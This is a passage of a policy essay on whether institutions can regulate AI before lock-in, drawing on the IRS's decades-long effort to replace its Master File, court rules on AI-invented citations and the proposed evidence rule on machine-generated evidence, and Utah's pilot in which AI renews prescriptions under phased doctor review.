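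Concentration does make the market easier to regulate. Three vendors supply four-fifths of hospitals, so a certification rule can reach most AI features in medical records without hospital inspections. A rule that ONC completed in December 2023 required certified products, from January 2025, to let users see how the developer had trained and tested any predictive tool supplied with them. The requirement took effect about two years after the release of ChatGPT, far quicker than the ban on information blocking, although most hospitals were already using predictive models by then. It was also easier to reverse, and in December 2025, less than a year after it took effect, the office proposed to remove it.

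## Old government computer systems and the cost of replacing them

Some government computer systems have run for 50 or 60 years, and the US tax agency has been trying to replace one of them for most of that time. These systems show how long lock-in can last, which US hospitals can't yet show because they have depended on electronic records for only about a decade. The length of lock-in matters because if institutions usually escaped within a few years, setting a rule too late would do only temporary harm.

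### The systems that most need replacing

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) covers 69 old federal systems. GAO, Congress's auditor, asked 24 large agencies to each name the three systems they most needed to modernize. It scored these systems on 16 attributes, including age, programming language, security risk and operating cost, and identified the 11 with the highest scores.

| Agency | Age in years | Outdated language | Modernization plan |
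|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | None |
| Treasury, first system | 59 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Treasury, second system | 51 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | Complete, due December 2028 |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Incomplete, due 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | Incomplete, due 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Incomplete |
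| Homeland Security | 30 | No | Complete, due September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | None |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | Complete, due August 2027 |

A complete plan sets milestones, describes the work and explains what will happen to the old system. The outdated languages include COBOL, a business language from 1959, and assembly code, in which programmers write a processor's instructions one by one. Seven of the 11 systems have known security weaknesses.

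Their median age is 41 years, but that isn't how long a typical government system lasts, because GAO chose them partly for their age and such lists leave out systems that agencies replaced on time. A fairer test is whether agencies modernize a system soon after auditors mark it as urgent. GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) named ten such systems, aged 8 to 51 years, which GAO had picked from 65. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop. At that pace, half of such systems would still be waiting about 11 years after GAO named them. Ten systems are too few for a precise estimate, but agencies clearly don't modernize most such systems within a few years.

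Planning has hardly improved either. In 2019, two of the ten agencies had complete modernization plans and three had none. In 2025, three of the 11 systems had complete plans and two had none. Nearly a decade ago, GAO asked the White House budget office to make agencies identify the systems they need to modernize, and the office still hasn't done so. GAO then suggested that Congress require modernization plans, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

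The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of it to operate and maintain existing systems. That share includes the cost of running good systems, so it overstates the cost of old ones. FedScoop reports that the seven unfinished systems from the 2019 list cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run.

Britain has a similar problem. Legacy technology makes up 28% of IT estates, according to Government Transformation's *Government’s digital deficit revealed*, which summarizes the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025). City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* cites the same review as finding that half of central government's IT spending goes to maintaining old systems. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11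 government-wide digital strategies in 25 years, all meant partly to deal with legacy systems, yet the main database of criminal records still dated from 1974.

### Four attempts to replace the Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept Americans' personal tax accounts in the Individual Master File since 1962, according to FCW (2016). Virtually all of the agency's other software depends directly or indirectly on the file's output, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), and the agency collects more than $4.9 trillion a year.

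The IRS started work on a replacement in 1968, six years after the Master File went live. IEEE Spectrum's *IRS Warned Congress of “Catastrophic System Failure”* puts the proposed cost at $1.8 billion. The plan would have decentralized the files and let staff work on them interactively, which raised fears about taxpayers' privacy. The government dropped it in 1978 over those fears and over doubts about its costs and benefits. GAO's *An Analysis of IRS' Proposed Tax Administration System* (1978) notes that the IRS then sought money to upgrade the old system instead.

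The second attempt began in the mid-1980s, and Congress halted it in 1995, according to Government Executive's *Road to Perdition* (2004). Estimates of the spending range from $2 billion to $4 billion. Government Executive's *Crashing Computers* (1997) lists few results beyond a prototype scanning machine and better telephone systems. Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die* reports that a national commission blamed the lack of a consistent long-term vision.

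In 1999 the IRS launched its third attempt to replace the Master File. It originally planned to run old and new records side by side and keep them synchronized, but soon decided to move taxpayers to the new database in groups (Daukantas, *IRS to upgrade file system gradually*, 2000). By 2003 the head of the IRS said of the Master File, "That's something we have failed at" (GCN, *CADE studies should provide IRS direction*, 2003). The new database was due in 2006, but it ended up working alongside the Master File without replacing it, according to FCW.

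The fourth attempt began in 2009 and is still going. One major milestone slipped nine years, from 2014 to 2023. The IRS then suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved their staff to higher priorities, so the 2030 completion date no longer applied, Accounting Today reports. By September 2024, the IRS had spent $2 billion and was aiming to finish in fiscal year 2028. In March 2025, under a new administration, it paused all 23 of its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities.

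Accounts of what happened next conflict. Moore and DelBene (2025), two members of Congress, wrote that officials had told congressional staff in May 2025 that the IRS was giving up on replacing the code. Axios' *IRS green-lights DOGE overhaul, posing these risks to taxpayers, experts say* (2026) also describes the agency abandoning the overhaul for a shortcut that connects its data systems. But the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* lists parts of the replacement as finished. A new engine for the most complex processing has run in production since mid-2025. The IRS has also converted several of the programs that prepare transactions for the engine from the old code to Java, a modern language. Others still run in assembly code, and work on the programs that finalize accounts has not begun. After 58 years of trying, the IRS has replaced part of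 the Master File. Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the agency had not given GAO the details of its new plan.

### Why the IRS could not simply switch

Cost alone doesn't explain this. The IRS spent $2 billion over 15 years on the fourth attempt, about 0.003% of what it collects. In fiscal year 2024, it spent $512 million less on modernization than planned.

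One obstacle is that, after 60 years of amendments, the old program has become the standard for correct results. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, explains that the new engine's outputs had to match the old system's. Whenever they differed, the team had to work out whether the new code was wrong, the old system was wrong, or the difference was harmless. The tax code is public, but the program also contains decades of choices about how to apply it, some of which may not be written down anywhere else.

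The people who understand those choices are leaving. According to the Treasury's plan, new recruits are increasingly unfamiliar with the old programming languages, and most people who know them are eligible to retire. The IRS also lost more than 2,600 IT employees in 2025, 31% of its IT workforce.

There is also no safe time to switch. The IRS wanted the new engine to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before running it in parallel with the old one. When it became clear that the engine would miss that target, managers decided to start the parallel run anyway and fix defects along the way. They did not plan to run it in parallel during the peak of the tax season, so it would have first handled a full load after the switch in January 2025. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reports that the IRS postponed the switch until after that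 season, at a cost of up to $70 million. The delay was probably sensible, since a failure could have held up millions of refunds.

The same fear leads agencies to fund maintenance ahead of replacement, because people notice within weeks if a system is no longer maintained, but hardly anyone notices if its replacement is delayed by a year. New leaders can also restart the planning. According to GAO, the IRS had seven commissioners in the first eight months of 2025.

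### Whether AI makes old code easier to leave

AI could remove some of these obstacles. In March 2025 a senior IRS technology official said that generative AI could now extract the logic from old code, and that this was one reason the agency was rethinking its whole strategy (Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025)). Thomson Reuters reports that the agency set a goal of substantially finishing most of its key modernization projects within two years.

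The results so far are modest. The Treasury's plan reports that AI-assisted tools improved the performance of some of the new Java code, but not how much of the translation AI did or how much time it saved. In April 2026 Government Executive quoted an IRS technology employee who said managers expected AI to convert old systems very quickly, "but they don't have the right tools for us yet." This is one employee's view, and AI coding tools have kept improving since.

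Moore and DelBene asked the IRS who approves AI-written code and how it looks for hidden errors that standard tests might miss. Those are good questions, although their letter supports them with a loose summary of research on models from early 2025. The Master File is a favorable case for checking such code because the IRS can run the same tax records through the old and new programs and compare the results.

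Translating the code caused only part of the delay. The IRS set up the engine project in 2016 and put the engine into production nine years later. Even if AI had written the Java in a week, the IRS would still have had to test it against the old system, and the tax season comes only once a year. AI can help most with unreadable code and a shortage of programmers. It does less to reduce the risk of switching systems, and it can't stop a new commissioner from cancelling the plan.

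### A lasting system and a lasting delegation

The IRS could not easily replace the Master File, but elected politicians kept the right to decide who owes what. Congress has changed tax rates and credits many times since 1962, and programmers have put the changes into the old code. The Master File applies rules that people wrote, and much of its work is arithmetic with one right answer, so its long use doesn't show that AI will keep control of decisions for 60 years.

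AI services are also much easier to replace than mainframe programs. Agencies usually rent AI services, suppliers retire old models within a few years, and in 2026 the US government ordered agencies to stop using one supplier's models. An optimist can therefore reasonably expect few AI models to become as hard to replace as the Master File.

But a government office can keep delegating decisions to AI even as it replaces each system that makes them. Suppose a benefits office rents a model to assess claims and changes supplier every two years. In the third year it lets its caseworkers go and redesigns its forms around the software. After ten years it has used five different models, but AI has settled the claims throughout.

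Something similar has begun at the IRS, though with clerical work. MeriTalk reports that the loss of experienced IT purchasing staff delayed updates to the agency's paper-processing systems. In the 2026 tax season, outside vendors processed more than four times as many business paper returns as agency staff, according to FedScoop. The IRS could change vendors next year, but to do the work itself, it would have to rebuild a processing unit that shrank by 18% in a year.

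Staff cuts aren't always permanent. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS lost over a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, though its headcount hardly changed that year. Experienced caseworkers would be harder to replace than clerks who open and scan returns.

Frequent changes of AI model can change who qualifies for a benefit even when the policy stays the same. The Master File never had this problem because a tax bill has a correct amount, so the IRS could demand identical outputs. Two AI models asked to judge whether a claimant is too ill to work will sometimes disagree, and often neither answer is plainly wrong. If they agree on 95% of 100,000 claims and staff follow the model's advice, switching from one to the other changes the outcome for 5,000 people.

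The IRS planned to keep the Master File running in case the new engine failed. When an office delegates claims to AI, its fallback is the caseworkers whose salaries it hopes to save. GAO checks whether a modernization plan covers what will happen to the old system. A plan for delegating decisions to AI should also name the people who could resume making them.

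## How fast courts and bar associations wrote rules

Nearly every judge and lawyer now in practice learned to research and write without AI and could take that work back from it, so lock-in is probably further off than in tax processing. Courts also write many of their own rules without waiting for a legislature. If the second premise, that institutions can write rules while adoption is slow, holds in any field, it should hold in law.

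The table counts days from November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the three state rules at the end, it uses the dates they took effect.

| Day | Date | Step | Force | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | May 30, 2023 | Judge Starr's standing order, Texas | Binding in one courtroom | Certify that nobody used AI, or that a person checked its output |
| 204 | June 22, 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | Binding, under an old rule | $5,000 penalty for invented cases |
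| 351 | November 16, 2023 | State Bar of California guidance | Advisory | Apply existing duties to AI |
| 356 | November 21, 2023 | Fifth Circuit's proposed rule | Dropped in June 2024 | Certify as in Judge Starr's court |
| 377 | December 12, 2023 | Guidance for judges in England and Wales | Advisory | Check output, protect confidential data |
| 607 | July 29, 2024 | American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | Apply existing duties to AI |
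| 919 | June 6, 2025 | *Ayinde*, England | Binding, under old duties | Check citations or risk referral or contempt |
| 974 | July 31, 2025 | US federal judiciary's interim guidance | Advisory | Don't delegate core judicial functions |
| 1,279 | June 1, 2026 | New York's Part 161 | Binding | Check filings for invented material |
| 1,293 | June 15, 2026 | Florida's amended Rule 2.515 | Binding | Vouch that authorities exist |
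| 1,301 | June 23, 2026 | Connecticut's Section 4-9 | Binding | Verify citations and AI-produced evidence |

In *Mata*, an injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. He could penalize them without a rule on AI because Federal Rule 11 already required anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it.

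The American Bar Association (ABA) can't discipline lawyers, but most states base their conduct rules on its model rules, which Opinion 512 interprets. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand roughly what a tool can do and get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. If they bill by the hour, they may charge only for time they worked. How thoroughly they must check an output depends on the tool and the task. They may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgment. That comes close to a rule on decision rights, but because it only bars relying on AI "alone", a lawyer could still skim the AI's advice and pass it on.

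The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dropped its proposal after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. State courts later wrote rules anyway, and Florida's acted quickly. Several of the state's trial circuits had issued differing orders requiring people to disclose AI use. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these with one statewide duty and barred local disclosure requirements (*In re*, 2026). Anyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." The court acted on its own motion, took comments afterwards and put the rule into force in 18 days.

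New York doesn't require disclosure either. Lawyers there must review AI-assisted papers and independently make sure they contain nothing fabricated, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026). Connecticut's judges can end a case over a violation of their verification rule, Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports. Other courts prefer disclosure. A county court near Atlanta began requiring it in October 2026 after prosecutors used AI to draft motions in a murder case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

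How long courts took to regulate invented citations depends on which rule one counts. The three state rules took about three and a half years. But Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that New York's advisory committee argued that signing a paper already certifies that it contains nothing fictitious. On that view, a binding rule existed before ChatGPT. The new rules are useful because they make an old duty uniform and harder to overlook, but they are weak evidence that courts can quickly settle a question their old rules did not cover.

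### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

Parties in federal court have begun offering AI output as evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge must find an expert witness's methods reliable before a jury hears the expert's opinion, but a party might avoid this test by presenting the output without an expert. In his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. If a jury convicts mainly because software matched a face, the software may have decided the verdict.

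Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence. The committee published a draft in August 2025, after about two years of study, and took comments until February 2026. In May it decided not to recommend the rule for now. Its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, with exceptions for other proof of reliability. The party offering the evidence would also have to give reasonable notice.

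The committee planned to discuss the draft with technical experts and lawyers on October 15, 2026, according to Lexvisio (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Before that article appeared, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. Federal evidence rules normally take effect on December 1, so the earliest date would be December 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release.

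Some commenters told the committee that it should wait to see how AI develops because there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee is also considering a rule on deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a challenge to evidence as a deepfake. That may make the case for waiting stronger for this rule, but the figure leaves out any fake that nobody challenged.

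A defendant who doesn't know that software produced the evidence can't challenge it. The notice requirement would address this and is much less contentious than the question of when AI is reliable. The committee could adopt it separately from the rest of Rule 707 and learn from the challenges that follow.

Other courts may move sooner. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). The Canadian Judicial Council's advisory guidance for judges instead relies on existing evidence law (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

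### Adoption among lawyers and judges

In the ABA's annual technology survey, the share of lawyers reporting AI use at their firms rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. In the logistic model, that rise gives a *k* of about 1.2 a year, much closer to the fast case than the slow one. At that rate, adoption takes 3.8 years to go from 1% to 50%, slightly longer than New York took to put its rule into force.

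More recent figures are higher. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a summer 2026 Law360 Pulse survey, which found that 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms between academic years) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. These students matter for lock-in because they may become the first lawyers who never learn to do the work without AI. Some law schools, including Berkeley, now bar AI for most coursework, which should help preserve that skill.

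Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of US federal judges. Of the 112 who responded, about 60% said they used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily. Most of the judges contacted did not respond, so the true shares could be quite different. In an older UNESCO survey of 563 judges, prosecutors and other legal workers in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organization had provided guidelines or training. None of these surveys shows how much work judges or lawyers have delegated to AI.

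### What invented citations show about obedience

The fourth premise is that people will follow the rules. The best evidence comes from Paris researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). It listed 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

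When Vaquill downloaded the data in October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Many lawyers still didn't check, though they evidently had a clear duty to do so and a well-known example of its enforcement. Judge Castel's penalty had been worldwide news in 2023, and the ABA had published Opinion 512 in July 2024.

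Weak penalties may be part of the reason. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases. Where it gives a dollar figure, the median is $3,000, though one case cost more than $110,000. A busy lawyer who expects not to be caught may reasonably consider the risk small.

In *Ayinde*, England's High Court dealt with two cases together. In one of them, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, wrote that guidance "on its own is insufficient" and warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings. Even so, Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools in 2026. In one of these, a police officer, whom rules for lawyers don't cover, had asked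 Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence."

The database's 2,334 cases show that some lawyers break the rule, but not how often. Nobody knows how many lawyers use AI without checking its output and happen to avoid errors, or how many invented citations go unnoticed. The known cases are very few compared with the tens of millions of new cases that US state courts alone receive each year, and Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

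The quarterly counts for 2026 also suggest improvement. They fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The 2026 counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the database had only 690 in mid-December 2025. Even if courts issued about 80 more that month, he must have added well over 100 of the older decisions later.

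Charlotin attributes most of the decline in violations to better AI. If he is right, lawyers may be checking its output no more than before. They could eventually comply with Florida's rule almost perfectly while delegating everything else. A program can confirm that a case exists and even that a quotation is accurate. But Hicks describes research in which strong models wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Those errors can decide a case, and checking citations would not catch them.

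### When judges' own orders contained AI errors

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes, including quotations that didn't appear in their sources. Senator Chuck Grassley asked both that October whether they or their staff had used AI, as Wang reports in *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. They replied that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that their chambers had released the drafts before the usual checks. Neals put his ban on such use in writing, and Wingate added further review.

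The federal judiciary's interim guidance, which came out within days of the withdrawn orders, advises judges and staff to verify AI output and not to delegate core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also encourages courts to write their own policies, so the rules vary by courtroom. *'Read The Cases'* (Steele, 2026) reports that one federal judge in Connecticut bars his clerks from using generative AI for legal research and his interns from using it at all.

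A Georgia case from the same summer shows how an AI error can get into a court order even if nobody in the judge's office uses AI. US judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted, though the judges keep formal authority over them. In a divorce dispute, a trial judge signed one that relied on nonexistent cases, probably invented by AI. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer who had written it $2,500.

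Mistakes are easier to catch in a court than in a benefits office, because courts publish their reasons and the losing side has a lawyer with a strong incentive to look for errors. The errors in the two federal orders came to light this way within days. Opposing lawyers can check a quotation, but they can't tell whether a judge formed a view before asking for a draft or was persuaded by the draft.

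### Which decisions judges and arbitrators may delegate

California has some of the most detailed court rules on AI. Since September 2025, a binding state rule has required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy covering confidentiality, accuracy, bias and disclosure. The rule covers staff, and judges when they do administrative work, but judges deciding cases have only an advisory standard. New York's policy for its judges and staff limits them to approved tools and restricts what they may upload, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm. Those limits protect data but give little guidance on how far a judge may rely on an AI's answer.

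Judges have reason to be cautious about stricter rules, which might intrude on their independence and would be hard to enforce without examining how they think. They have also let human clerks draft opinions for generations without defining how much a clerk may decide. That gap matters more with AI because thousands of judges may rely on the same few models, while a clerk works for one judge.

Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on judges' use of AI in August 2024, 611 days after ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, two months after the release, a judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child's insurer had to waive fees for his therapy, and he included its answers in his ruling for the child. The Constitutional Court let the result stand because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. It held that judges may use AI for support but may not let it replace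 their reasoning or their assessment of evidence. It also ordered the judiciary's governing body to issue guidelines, which followed that December.

The Colombian ruling shows that a court can address delegation in under two years. It also relies on whether the judge formed his view before consulting the AI. This is a sensible test, similar to having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, but it depends on the judge's honesty because nobody else can easily know what he thought first.

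China's highest court published a policy even earlier, in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. It allows AI to assist judges but never to decide cases in their place. Since 2024 a court in Shenzhen has used a system that helps its judges at dozens of stages, from accepting a case to drafting the judgment. The policy formally leaves the decision to the judge, but a judge with hundreds of cases a year may have little time to replace the system's draft with a different judgment.

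Arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organization that administers disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. The AI analyzes the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews, edits and signs it. This counts as approval of each output on the scale of delegation, so the AI's influence on awards depends on how often arbitrators defer to its drafts.

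The parties to an arbitration consent to the process, and many may prefer a cheap, quick decision to a better one that costs more than the dispute is worth. But a bad award is much harder to correct than a bad court judgment. US courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, and an ordinary legal error usually isn't enough. Professional guidelines, including those of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators in London, advise arbitrators not to let AI make their decisions, but the guidelines are binding only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them.

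A random-sample audit would be unusually easy for cases decided on documents, because a second arbitrator can read exactly what the first one read. Courts could audit small claims and routine motions this way, though it would take some judges' time. They would then know how much they had delegated to AI before they had to decide how much to allow.

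## Medicine: boards, legislatures and prescribing by AI

State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, responded to AI much as the bar associations did. In April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release, the Federation of State Medical Boards published guidance that holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. The guidance is advisory because the Federation can't discipline anyone, but a state board can still punish a doctor who treats a patient negligently while using AI.

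Doctors began using AI without waiting for the guidance. In surveys by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, the share using AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. That gives a *k* of roughly 1 a year, close to the rate among lawyers. *Utah Becomes First State to Approve AI System for Prescription Renewals* (Pennic, 2026) puts adoption of AI note-taking at 79%, though it isn't clear whether that counts doctors or hospitals. Like the surveys of lawyers, these figures don't measure delegation, and having AI write notes delegates little by itself.

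Legislatures have set some binding rules. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a message about their health, and the state's medical board can discipline doctors who don't comply. A clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a doctor who approves messages at a glance could satisfy the law.

Prescribing was much more strictly regulated. State laws reserve it for licensed professionals, which leaves the authority with humans by default. Utah found a way to suspend that restriction for one company at a time.

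### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an office that can let a company use AI where a state rule would otherwise prevent it, if the head of the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* supports such sandboxes, arguing that they are often an easier way to try out new rules because legislatures can be slow to change statutes.

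Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, applied to renew prescriptions. Its contract appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, all three parties had signed it by October 24, 2025. The system went live that December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

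The program covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI checks a national prescription database and then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

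Utah's medical board learned of the program only after it was live. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, gives the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

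The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. It calls the board's role advisory. A footnote adds that doing such business outside a public meeting sidesteps the intent of the state's open meetings law.

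Utah bypassed the board of doctors that advises its medical regulator, but not the regulator itself. The director of the Division of Professional Licensing, which has the legal power to enforce the rules, signed the agreement. Doctronic had said in its proposal that the pilot would give the board a chance to learn and write suitable policies, and had promised to share results with the board.

### Three phases of review

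The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in steps.

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Person approves each output |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy | Person reviews afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Person checks samples |

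The signed text lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state later tightened the conditions for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only if the office approves. This is an improvement, because a system could be reliable with allergy pills but poor with blood thinners. The office also took two drugs off the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

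Utah set a standard for a second company, Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The AI passes only if doctors agree with it on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Doctronic's early results would probably not meet that standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports data from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second doctor looked at the case. In all, at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI passed a case to a doctor instead, the doctors agreed with that choice 69% of the time and thought the AI was overcautious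 the rest.

These figures come from a small sample, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%.

A trial of this size also can't rule out rare, serious harm. If nobody is seriously harmed in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 such renewals, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. The first two phases can therefore catch a system that is often wrong, but they could easily miss one that seriously harms one patient in a thousand.

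The doctors also judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might never learn of it and would approve the renewal in good faith. Niu's emperors had the same problem with the secretaries and eunuchs who controlled their documents. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That is a sensible benchmark, but two doctors with the same incomplete file can agree and both be wrong. A better test would be to have some patients repeat the interview with a doctor who hasn't seen the AI's notes.

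About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence that patients were better off. Most measures of benefit were due in later phases. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

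### Whether the AI renews prescriptions on its own

Accounts of the pilot seem to conflict. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the system "autonomous" and the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, described an AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor. But in April the department told the medical board that a doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

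Utah's agreement with Doctronic permits autonomous renewal in its later phases, but the pilot hasn't reached them. In July 2026, Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on November 4, about 11 months after launch, that a licensed practitioner still authorized every request.

The agreement's original 12 months ended in October, so the office has presumably extended it. When Doctronic signed, the law allowed one 12-month extension. Since May 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) has allowed two, so a pilot can now run for three years.

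The long first phase is weak evidence that institutions can control the pace of delegation. The company wanted to advance, and the state didn't automatically let it through on a fixed date. But low patient enrollment could also explain the delay, especially now that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions.

### First prescriptions for acne

While Doctronic remained in phase one, Utah approved a pilot that delegates more to AI. Nolla Health's app diagnoses acne and issues a patient's first prescription, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Adults scan their faces and answer health questions, and the AI chooses among eight skin treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The AI can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

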